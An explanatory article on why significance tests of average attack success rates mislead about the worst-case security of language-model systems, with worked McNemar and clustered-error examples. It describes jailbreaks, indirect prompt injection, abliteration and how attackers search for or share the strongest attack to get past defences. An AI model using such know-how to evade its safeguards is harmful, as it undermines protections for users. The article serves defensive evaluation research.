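# Why pairwise significance tests on attack success rates mislead about worst-case security

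## What attack success rates and significance tests measure

The usual way to measure how well an AI system resists deliberate misuse is to run a collection of known attacks against it and calculate the percentage that succeed. This percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), is now the standard number for comparing two systems, two attack methods, or one system with and without a defence. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on attacks against language models, compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them evaluated attacks by ASR alone.

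Some comparisons add a significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The test concerns the average over the attacks in the collection, but a real attacker can pick whichever attack works best. This mismatch causes much of the trouble with these comparisons.

### Attacks, goals and judges

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks because the attacker is the person using the model. Prompt injection adds an attacker's instructions to those the model should follow. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts these instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else.

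A goal is one harmful outcome the attacker wants, such as a forbidden answer or an unauthorised tool call (an action the model takes through other software, like sending an email). An attack is a method or template the attacker applies to a goal to make the system comply. An item is one attack applied to one goal, usually one row of the test set, and an attempt is one run of an item against a system. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

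ASR is the share of items, goals or attempts that the judge counts as successes, and the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose a tester tries five attacks on each of ten goals, and exactly one attack succeeds on each goal. The ASR is 20% over the 50 attack-goal pairs and 100% over the ten goals. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, count trials, while *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, counts conversations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found in their reading of the literature that definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that released code often omits the calculation.

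The last term is the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST distinguishes, for example, an attacker who can only send queries from one who controls documents the model reads or can alter the model itself. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. In their account, the threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and under what conditions the attacker works.

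The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent unchanged harmful requests to a model. The success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual check.

Judge error can also make two equally secure systems look different. Write α for the true probability of success, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR that a tester should expect is

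expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. With enough items, this spurious 14-point gap would be highly statistically significant.

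Goals can be faulty too. The same team re-examined ten "political activities" prompts from an earlier large study, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the prompts, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### What a significance test does

Suppose 60 of 200 attacks succeed against a system, giving an ASR of 30%. Another 200 attacks of the same sort would probably give a slightly different figure. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains this by treating the test questions as drawn from an imagined "question universe". The observed average is only an estimate of the average over that universe, which is the quantity of interest.

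The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value because of random sampling. For a share p̂ of n independent items, it is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 24% to 36%. If the method's assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true value in the long run, but that doesn't mean this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

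That simple interval breaks down near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 items succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as though the tester had proved the system unbreakable. Several recent attack papers therefore use the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 runs between the two values of

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For no successes in 100 items it runs from 0% to 3.7%, a more believable account of what 100 failures can establish.

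A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference between two things is zero. If the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true, the p-value would be the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed one. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

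Misreadings of p-values are very common. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 of them, including the belief that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The paper also stresses that a small p-value is a sign that the data fit poorly with the whole set of assumptions behind the test, and doesn't show which of them is wrong. A statistically significant difference may also be unimportant, since a large enough study will detect trivial differences.

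### Two tests for comparing success rates

When two systems face separate sets of items, the textbook choice is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the two ASRs, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, and p̂ is the ASR over both sets together. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means a p-value below 0.05. If 60 of 200 items succeed against one system and 78 of a different 200 succeed against another, the gap is nine percentage points, z is 0.09/0.0475 = 1.89, and p is about 0.058, just short of significance at the 0.05 level.

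A nonsignificant result does not show that two systems are equally secure. In a smaller test with 20 items per system, if 4 attacks succeed against one system and 8 against the other, the p-value is about 0.17, even though one ASR is double the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to 48 points, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a very large one. Claiming that the systems are about equally secure requires an interval narrow enough to rule out every difference that would matter, and 20 items per system are too few for that.

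Testers often run the same items against both systems, which makes the z-test inappropriate. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which evaluates a defence for AI agents, rejects an unpaired test for this reason. Some items are hard or easy for every system, so comparing outcomes item by item removes a lot of noise. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular capability benchmarks.

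McNemar's test does the item-by-item comparison for yes/no outcomes. It uses only the items on which the systems differ. If b items break only system A and c items break only system B, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

or, with a "continuity correction" that makes it more cautious,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Under the null hypothesis, an item that breaks just one of the systems is as likely to break A as B. The larger χ² is, the less consistent the observed split is with equal chances.

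Suppose systems A and B face the same 200 items. Twelve break only A, 30 break only B, and the other 158 break both or neither. The corrected statistic is (|30 − 12| − 1)²/42 = 289/42 = 6.88, giving a p-value of about 0.009. If the two systems were equally breakable on average, a split at least this lopsided would occur about nine times in a thousand.

B's ASR is nine points (18/200) higher than A's. The standard error of a paired difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, here 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The z-test above had the same nine-point gap but gave p = 0.058, and the evidence is stronger here because both systems faced the same items.

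Statisticians disagree about which version of McNemar's test to use. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the main versions on 9,595 scenarios in which the null hypothesis is true and a test should reject it at most 5% of the time.

| Version | Average rate of false rejection | Highest rate | p-value for the 12–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
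| Plain χ² | 4.3% | 5.4% | 0.005 |
| With continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.009 |
| Exact (binomial) | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.008 |
| Mid-p (a softened exact test) | 3.5% | 5.0% | 0.005 |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the corrected and exact versions of the test, because these versions are conservative and miss real differences. The choice of version doesn't change the result for A and B. It matters more when a conservative version finds no significant difference between two systems and a reader takes that as reassurance.

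### How often papers run such tests

Until recently, hardly any papers on language-model safety tested differences in attack success rate (ASR) for statistical significance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo et al., 2025) reviewed 40 such papers published from 2022 to 2025 and found statistical methods in four. Two of the four used them for something other than variation in ASR, and the other two reported precision and recall, which describe how accurately a classifier sorts cases and are not significance tests. Going by the review's own descriptions, then, none of the 40 papers tested a difference in ASR. Forty is a small sample, but the omission is also common outside security. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0%.

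Papers from 2026 seem to test for significance more often, though this impression rests on only a few examples. Chen and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare attacks rather than systems. On one Google model, their automated method succeeded in 58% of trials, against 23.6% for the best hand-written template. *EvoSafeHarness* reports Wilson intervals and exact McNemar tests for 15 comparisons of 70 attack tasks each, and its defence significantly lowered ASR in 13 of them. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for rates from 5,000 runs (1,000 prompts, five random seeds each).

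Papers still apply these tests inconsistently. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports Wilson intervals but compares totals with Pearson's χ² test, which ignores any pairing. For two systems, the χ² statistic is the square of the two-proportion z statistic. *PACE* (2026), on a defence for tool-using agents, names the exact McNemar test as its method for formal comparisons, but presents its main results as plain percentages and makes no claim of significance.

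A significance test can also be carried out correctly on results from a doubtful set-up. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how well defences hold up against encoded requests. The largest benefit was a 63-point drop in ASR, but it came from a protocol that showed the defence the plain request behind the encoding, which no deployed defence would see. When the defence read only what an attacker would send, the drop was 3 points and no longer significant.

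Adding significance tests was still an improvement on reporting percentages alone. A reader who sees only 30% and 39% cannot tell whether the systems differ or the gap is due to chance in a short list of prompts, and a test addresses that doubt. Confidence intervals probably serve readers better than p-values. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people read statistics, readers who see intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect exists or doesn't, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

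### What a significant result licenses

The p-value of 0.009 for A and B supports only the claim that B breaks more often than A on average over items like these 200. The test also assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful when many share an attack or a goal.

Concluding that A is more secure requires more than a significant difference in attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. A significance test can support the claim that the new treatment raises three-year survival. Whether it is the better treatment also depends on side effects and cost, and therefore on whether three-year survival was the right thing to measure.

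A defender usually wants to know whether a capable attacker can find any way in, and the mean difference often doesn't measure that. Twelve of the 200 items broke A but not B, so an attacker who wants what one of those twelve delivers already has a working attack on A, the system with the better score. In McNemar's test, those twelve successes only offset part of the 30 items that broke B but not A.

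## Deciding whether the question is about average or worst-case attacks

Security textbooks tell defenders to expect an intruder to use any available way in, a rule one textbook calls the Principle of Easiest Penetration. Herley (2014) quotes this rule in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* to dispute it, at least for ordinary online crime. Under the rule, a claim that a system is secure must hold for every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in how researchers judge each other's papers, where "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential".

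Pairwise tests compare average attack success rates, so they are evidence about security only to the extent that those averages reflect the attackers a defender is worried about.

### Two summaries of the same results

For a system S and an attack a, write p(S, a) for the share of goals that a achieves against S. A test set gives each attack a weight w(a), and the weights add up to 1. If a tester tries each of m attacks once on every goal, each weight is 1/m. The ASR over all items is then the weighted mean

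mean(S) = Σ w(a) × p(S, a)

and a pairwise test concerns the difference mean(A) − mean(B). An attacker who knows which attack works best, and uses it, succeeds at the rate

max(S) = the largest p(S, a) over the available attacks

Within a test set, the worst-case success rate is the success rate of the strongest attack. A real attacker may have attacks that the tester never tried, so the true maximum could be higher.

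The mean constrains the maximum only loosely. The maximum can't be lower than the mean, and if the m attacks are weighted equally, it can't be more than m times the mean, because an attack with success rate p alone adds p/m to the mean. With 20 attacks and a mean ASR of 5%, the strongest attack could achieve anywhere from 5% to 100% of the goals. The two means alone would show that A has the lower maximum only if B's mean were more than 20 times A's.

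### An example where the two disagree

Suppose two new hypothetical systems, again called A and B, are tested on 1,000 items that pair each of 50 goals with each of 20 attacks. Against A, one attack achieves all 50 goals and the other 19 achieve none. Against B, every attack achieves the same five goals, and no attack achieves any of the other 45.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful items, out of 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
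| ASR over items | 5% | 10% |
| Goals that fall to the strongest attack | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Strongest-attack rate | 100% | 10% |

Five items break both systems, namely A's one working attack applied to B's five weak goals. That leaves 45 items that break only A and 95 that break only B. McNemar's statistic, with the continuity correction, is

χ² = (|45 − 95| − 1)² / 140 = 2401/140 = 17.15

and the p-value is about 0.00003. The 95% confidence interval puts B's ASR between 2.7 and 7.3 points above A's. On the usual reading, A is clearly the more secure system. Yet an attacker who knows the right attack can achieve every goal against A, and only a tenth of them against B.

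(The calculation treats the 1,000 items as independent, which they obviously aren't. A test that allowed for this would still be a test of the mean.)

A lower mean therefore doesn't imply a lower maximum, or vice versa, since B has the lower maximum but the higher mean. The mean and maximum are certain to agree only when one system does at least as well as the other against every attack. In that case, it does at least as well on the maximum and on the mean, whatever the weights. A tester can look for this pattern by tabulating existing results by attack, although with few goals per attack, some of the apparent pattern will be noise.

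### More items and different weights

Suppose the tester collects 500 goals instead of 50 and the same pattern holds, so that 450 items break only A and 950 break only B. The statistic rises to 178, the p-value falls to around 10⁻⁴⁰, and the confidence interval narrows to between 4.3 and 5.7 points. The strongest-attack rates are still 100% and 10%. More items reduce the random error in the estimated mean, but A looked safe because the test averages over attacks, and a larger sample doesn't change that.

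If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is already wide, from about 42% to 58%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) say the real uncertainty is probably much larger, because the prompts a system meets in use may not come from the same simple distribution as the benchmark. The interval doesn't account for this difference, and a bigger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

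Changing the weights can reverse the result. In the example, B's mean is 10% under any weights, since every attack achieves the same five goals. A's mean equals the weight on the one attack that works on it, so A comes out ahead if that weight is below 10% and behind if it is above. With 20 equally weighted attacks the weight is 5%, so A wins. If the test set had happened to include two more variants of that attack, and they worked equally well on A and no better on B, three attacks in 22 would break A. Its ASR would be 13.6%, and McNemar's test would favour B with a p-value of about 0.01. Neither the systems nor their strongest-attack rates would have changed, because extra copies of an attack don't affect a maximum.

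Changing the weights on the attacks can reverse the ranking of any two systems if each does better than the other against at least one attack. Putting nearly all the weight on an attack where one system does better makes that system win, and moving the weight to an attack where it does worse makes it lose.

Real comparisons seem to have this problem quite often. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared models that use software tools, delivering the same malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. Of 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) swapped places between the two routes. Two unrelated rankings would be expected to disagree on about half the pairs. For each of the 35, which model has the lower combined ASR depends on how the tester divides the items between outputs and descriptions. Fewer pairs, 15 of the 78, swapped places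 in a comparison involving the worst surface.

Someone who reports an average should therefore be able to defend the weights. The same problem arises in the analysis of algorithms. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) lists as one benefit of a good worst-case guarantee that users don't have to work out which inputs matter for their application. An average-case claim needs a probability distribution over inputs, and for attacks on AI systems, that distribution is usually determined by which attacks the test's author managed to collect.

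### What an attack success rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way of making this choice explicit, which they take from measurement theory in the social sciences. Because they treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that the threat model defines, comparing two ASRs is really a way of comparing two underlying quantities. Those quantities also depend on an aggregation step, which turns the results of individual attacks into one number. Much of the trouble with averages comes in here, because the same runs can yield several different quantities. Two that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish are

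Best = max over attacks of P(a random goal falls to that attack)

Top = P(a random goal falls to at least one of the attacks)

For "Best", the attacker must use one attack for every goal. For "Top", the attacker can switch attacks between goals, so "Top" is never lower than "Best" and may be much higher. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts "Best" as the correct summary of the strongest single attack but recommends reporting more, because different variants may succeed on different prompts. In the example, the two happen to be equal, at 100% for A and 10% for B.

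Chouldechova and colleagues list six quantities of this sort from jailbreak papers, and none of them is a plain mean over a list of different attacks. That mean does fit a threat model, but an odd one in which the attacker picks an attack at random from the tester's list, tries it once on a random goal, and then gives up.

The framework sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, holds if comparing the exact values of the underlying quantities would support the claim. A medical trial would fail it by comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The authors found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of jailbreaks, which gave one method 392 responses per prompt and the other a single response. The second, measurement validity, holds if the ASRs accurately measure those quantities. The tested goals must represent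 the goals of interest, and the judge's errors must not distort the comparison.

A tester can precisely measure the wrong thing. In the paper's example, a tester could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it very accurately.

In the invented example, measurement validity isn't in question, and the two means are comparable because they come from the same goals, attacks and formula. Whether the comparison is conceptually coherent depends on the claim. If the claim is that A falls less often to an attack drawn at random from this list, the comparison is coherent and the p-value is relevant (leaving aside the dependence between items). But a lower mean would be poor evidence that A is safer against someone determined to break it, even if the tester knew both means exactly. The tester can't use a significance test to decide which of these claims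 they need to make.

### Mass attacks

Sometimes the average is the right thing to compare, and Herley makes the best-known argument for this. He points out that two billion internet users can't each face an attacker who keeps trying until something works, as the textbook model of one defender and one attacker assumes. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users never face anyone that persistent.

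Criminals who want money also have to make a profit on average, after covering the cost of their failed attempts. This favours attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, such as phishing emails. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a mass attacker therefore faces a "sum-of-effort" defence, in which everyone's precautions count, rather than a weakest-link one. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than it brought in.

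If attackers use a fixed mix of attacks on AI systems, with shares w(a), then N attacks on system S should produce about N × mean(S) successes. The system with the lower mean will suffer fewer. When each success does about the same damage, the number of successes is what the defender should care about.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the real mix of attacks in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 cases. 54 templates accounted for 95% of these, and the most common one made up about 23%. Many of the cases weren't really malicious, since site owners also use injections to protect their content or detect bots. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance never rose above 8%. A test set that weights every attack equally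 would look little like this traffic. If A's one working attack had the same 23% share as the most common template, A's mean would be 23% and B's would still be 10%.

Even with the right weights, the average is appropriate only if the mix of attacks doesn't respond to the system being tested. Herley's argument is about averaging over victims, and it doesn't imply that attackers will spread their effort over many attacks. A criminal who needs to keep the cost per target low has a strong reason to look for one template that works almost everywhere, and such a template exists against A. The mix is plausibly unaffected by a small product that reads the same web pages as hundreds of others and isn't worth targeting specifically, but this is much less plausible for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

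For the average to be the right measure, the damage from separate attacks also has to add up in a fairly simple way. It may well do so for a chatbot that sometimes promotes the wrong shop. But if a system guards a single valuable secret, one successful attack in twenty is enough to expose it, and the 19 failures don't reduce the damage.

So far, evidence from the open web suggests most attackers aren't trying very hard. Google scanned archived web pages and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results, with no significant number of advanced attacks. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and the company expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated. The scan left out most social media and looked for known patterns, so it was better at finding unsophisticated attacks than new ones.

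The economics of attacks may also be changing. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) accept that attackers have generally had to choose between breadth (cheap attacks on millions of people) and depth (a costly attack on one valuable target), but argue that language models could let them do both. In one test, a language model searched emails from the energy company Enron and found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. The search cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but they expected prices to keep falling. If tailoring an attack to each target becomes cheap, an attacker has less reason to send everyone the same mix of attacks, and the case for using a fixed average gets weaker.

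### Regression tests and attackers who cannot search

Developers often run a fixed set of attacks on each new version of a system to check whether an update has broken something. An average success rate is reasonable for this because the goal is to detect a change, which doesn't require the attacks to be a representative sample.

Comparing two versions of a system on the same benchmark requires the test set to stay out of the training data. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which developers train the new version on the benchmark without the testers' knowledge. The comparison is then no longer valid, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

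The developer also needs to check the results for each attack. Suppose A is an update to B. In the regression test, the ASR halves from 10% to 5%, with a tiny p-value, and a team that reads only this will release the update. But 45 items broke only after the update, and all of them use the same attack. Sorting the newly broken items by attack would reveal this in about a minute. A regression test is safe to rely on if someone does this every time and doesn't treat an unchanged average as proof of security.

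Averages can also be the right measure when attackers can't search for the attack that works. Suppose an attacker has one try, gets no feedback, and doesn't know which of the 20 attacks is best. If they choose an attack at random, they achieve a random goal 5% of the time against A and 10% against B, so A is the safer system in this case.

These conditions easily fail, however. They require that attackers have no copy of the system to practise on and that nobody publishes which attacks worked. Even a few attempts can change which system is safer. An attacker who can try three different randomly chosen attacks on a goal has a 15% chance of success against A but only 10% against B.

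*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) measured how much searching can help an attacker. The attacks targeted Laya, a small open model that chooses between given options instead of writing text. Against a version protected by an input filter, the average attack string succeeded on 18% of items, while an attacker who could try 34 strings on each item and keep the best one succeeded on 84%. For another version, trained to resist some of the attacks, the corresponding rates were 5% and 58%. This attacker could see the model's output probabilities, which a commercial service might hide, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. Still, anyone defending the use of an average on these grounds should be able to explain what stops the attacker from searching. Rate limits and account bans might stop one person, but they won't stop people from sharing a template that works.

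### Whether averages track the worst case in practice

Real systems may rarely look like A and B. If some models are weaker against all kinds of attack, the mean and the maximum will rank them in much the same order, and whichever is easier to measure will be enough.

There is decent evidence that ranking models without any attack gives a similar order to ranking them under many attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested 33 open models on 300 harmful prompts. They used six attack methods that together produced 727 versions of each prompt, and counted a prompt as broken if any version succeeded. They then ranked the models again using only the original prompts. Across model families, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall correlation of 0.83. The Kendall figure implies that, ignoring ties, about one pair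 of models in twelve changed order. The full set of attacks took about half an hour of GPU time per prompt, while the original prompt took about a second.

The plain requests predicted the models' order much better than the level of risk. They generally succeeded less than 5% of the time except against very weak models, so a low score didn't mean that a model could withstand the full set of attacks. The method also needed at least 50 prompts to rank models well, and all the models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

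In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the mean attack success rate and the strongest attack's success rate also rank the models in the same order when Qwen3 is the judge. The mean over eight attacks was 10% against Llama 2, 23% against a smaller Qwen3 model and 47% against Vicuna, while the strongest attack on each reached 30%, 50% and 100%. This is weak confirmation because the attacks had unequal budgets and the comparison covers only three models.

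*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.969, between models' ASRs on general and specialised search datasets, and concludes that vulnerability is mainly a property of the model. But this comparison varies the dataset, not the attack. It suggests that results carry over to new datasets, and is weaker evidence about whether a model that resists most attacks will resist the best one.

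In other results, switching from average to worst-case attacks changes the ranking. *INSEP* (2026) compares defences against abliteration, a way of editing an open model so that it stops refusing requests. The main scores average the harm over several attacks, but an appendix recalculates them using the worst attack on each defence. In the recalculation, the top defence kept its overall lead and came first on seven of eight base models, but another defence, ART, replaced RR in second place. The winner lost 7% of its score, while a defence called LAT lost 58%. The average was enough to identify the winner, but it could have misled a reader choosing among the other defences.

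Uneven defences seem common in models that use tools. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 13 models connected to outside software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Ten of them strongly resisted some kinds of attack but were markedly vulnerable to others.

The gap between the mean and the maximum can also be larger for better systems. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on injections meant to corrupt compliance documents. Qwen2.5-7B had a mean ASR of 89.7%, so its worst category could be at most 10.3 points higher. GPT-4o averaged 55.8%, but falsification attacks succeeded every time. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 10.7%, with rates of 5% or less on four categories, but falsification attacks succeeded 45% of the time, more than four times its average. Averages are therefore likely to be least informative about well-defended systems, where people most want a careful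 comparison. The good correlations above come largely from small open models and may not hold for stronger ones.

An average is also less likely to reflect the worst case when developers have trained a system against particular attacks. Khan and P found that training on some families of attack cut the success of unfamiliar injected sentences from 33% to 3%, but reduced the success of character-level edits only from 25% to 20%. Such training can greatly lower an average while leaving the attacker's best option nearly as good as before. Before using an average to estimate the worst case, a tester would want evidence that the two agree for similar systems with similar defences, on attacks those defences weren't built to stop.

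### When every system fails in the worst case

The maximum can also fail to distinguish between systems. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, the strongest attack reached 100% success against both Vicuna and Qwen3, though their mean success rates were 87% and 74%. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the non-random defences it tested had close to zero robustness against attackers with full access to the model. The paper adds that this doesn't make the defences worthless in practice.

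A system that stops nearly everyone except a research team with unlimited access seems more secure than one that also fails against weaker attackers. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a middle course between average and worst-case robustness, in which image classifiers are trained to withstand most small changes to an image instead of all of them, partly because training for the worst case can be overly conservative.

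Someone still has to decide what "most" means, which for attacks again requires choosing weights. It is usually better to first make the threat model more realistic, for example by removing access to the model's internals or limiting the number of queries, and then compare the strongest remaining attacks. If a widely shared template still achieves every attack goal on both systems, there is little point in comparing their average success rates.

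## Correcting the test for attacks that are related to each other

The p-value of 0.00003 for systems A and B was calculated as if the 1,000 items were independent. But the items come from only 20 attacks and 50 goals, and an attack that breaks A on the first few goals will probably break it on many of the rest. In this example, the difference between A and B is no longer significant after standard corrections for this dependence.

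### Why items are related

Test items are most obviously related when they use the same attack. A tester typically writes a template once and applies it to every goal, so if a system detects the template, most of those items fail together. Items that share a goal are also related, since some requests are mild enough that almost any template gets an answer. Paraphrases are even more closely related, and ten rewordings of one template may provide little more information than the original.

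Repeated answers to the same prompt are also related. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts the model gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. On one of those four, about half of the sampled responses were problematic, though such responses were very rare overall. The 1,640 responses are therefore not independent trials.

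Items can also share an author, which may be a language model. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compare 33 supervision systems, filters that flag harmful requests, harmful answers or attacks. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored highest by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of harmful prompts. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of those prompts. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic prompts, its score fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to shortlist synthetic prompts, and the two Claude models they tested did 12 and 20 points better on synthetic prompts than on the others. The researchers can't rule out that the shortlist favoured prompts that are easy for Claude.

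Author effects are hard to correct for. If one person or model wrote the whole test set, the data can't show how different the results would have been with another author.

### The design effect

A cluster is a group of items whose outcomes are related. If every cluster has m items, and r is the correlation between two items in the same cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by roughly

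design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

Suppose the 200 items from the earlier example, 60 of which succeeded, came from eight templates applied to 25 goals each. Even a correlation of 0.1 within templates gives a design effect of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 200 items provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the ASR widens from 24–36% to 18–42%.

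*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on a maths benchmark with many variants of each problem template. A small model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which makes the square root of the design effect 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.24.

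The correlation varies a lot between test sets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.03. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the paper behind the Anthropic guidance mentioned earlier, found that accounting for correlation between questions about the same passage made the standard error 3.05 times larger on one reading test but only 1.10 times larger on another. The corresponding design effects are about 9.3 and 1.2. A tester therefore has to estimate the correlation from data like their own.

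Kaur warns against treating the effective sample size as a real number of trials. It is an approximation for variances, so putting it into an exact formula for counts is only a rough shortcut. Kaur recommends reporting the usual exact interval, calculated from the real number of items, alongside an interval from a model that includes the correlation.

### The clustered standard error of a paired difference

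A paired comparison needs the correlation between differences, not between raw outcomes. For each item, let d be 1 if the item breaks only A, −1 if it breaks only B, and 0 otherwise, and let d̄ be the average of d over all n items. Miller gives the clustered standard error as

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

where c runs over clusters, and i and j each run over all the items in a cluster. An easier way to compute the same thing is to add up the deviations d − d̄ within each cluster, square each total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. If items in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the totals are large. If they are unrelated, the deviations largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

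In the running example, d̄ is −0.05. The one attack that A is weak against breaks only A on 45 goals and both systems on the other five, so its 50 deviations from d̄ add up to 45 + 50 × 0.05 = 47.5. Each of the other 19 attacks breaks only B on five goals, so its deviations add up to −5 + 2.5 = −2.5. The squares of these 20 totals sum to 47.5² + 19 × 2.5² = 2,375, and the standard error is (√2,375)/1,000 = 0.0487, more than four times the standard error for independent items.

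Clustering by goal works the same way. The five weak goals each have a total of −18 and the other 45 each have a total of 2, so the squared totals sum to 1,800 and the standard error is 0.0424.

Neither calculation is complete, because items that share an attack are related and so are items that share a goal. Two-way clustering allows for both. It adds the two clustered variances and subtracts the variance calculated as if all items were independent, since each item's own squared deviation is counted in both. Here the standard error is √(2,375 + 1,800 − 137.5)/1,000 = 0.0635.

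| Clusters | Standard error | z | p-value | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0117 | −4.26 | 0.00002 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | 0.0487 | −1.03 | 0.30 | 58 |
| Goals | 0.0424 | −1.18 | 0.24 | 76 |
| Both | 0.0635 | −0.79 | 0.43 | 34 |

With two-way clustering, the 95% interval for the difference runs from A being 17 points better to A being 7 points worse, so there is no longer significant evidence that A is more secure.

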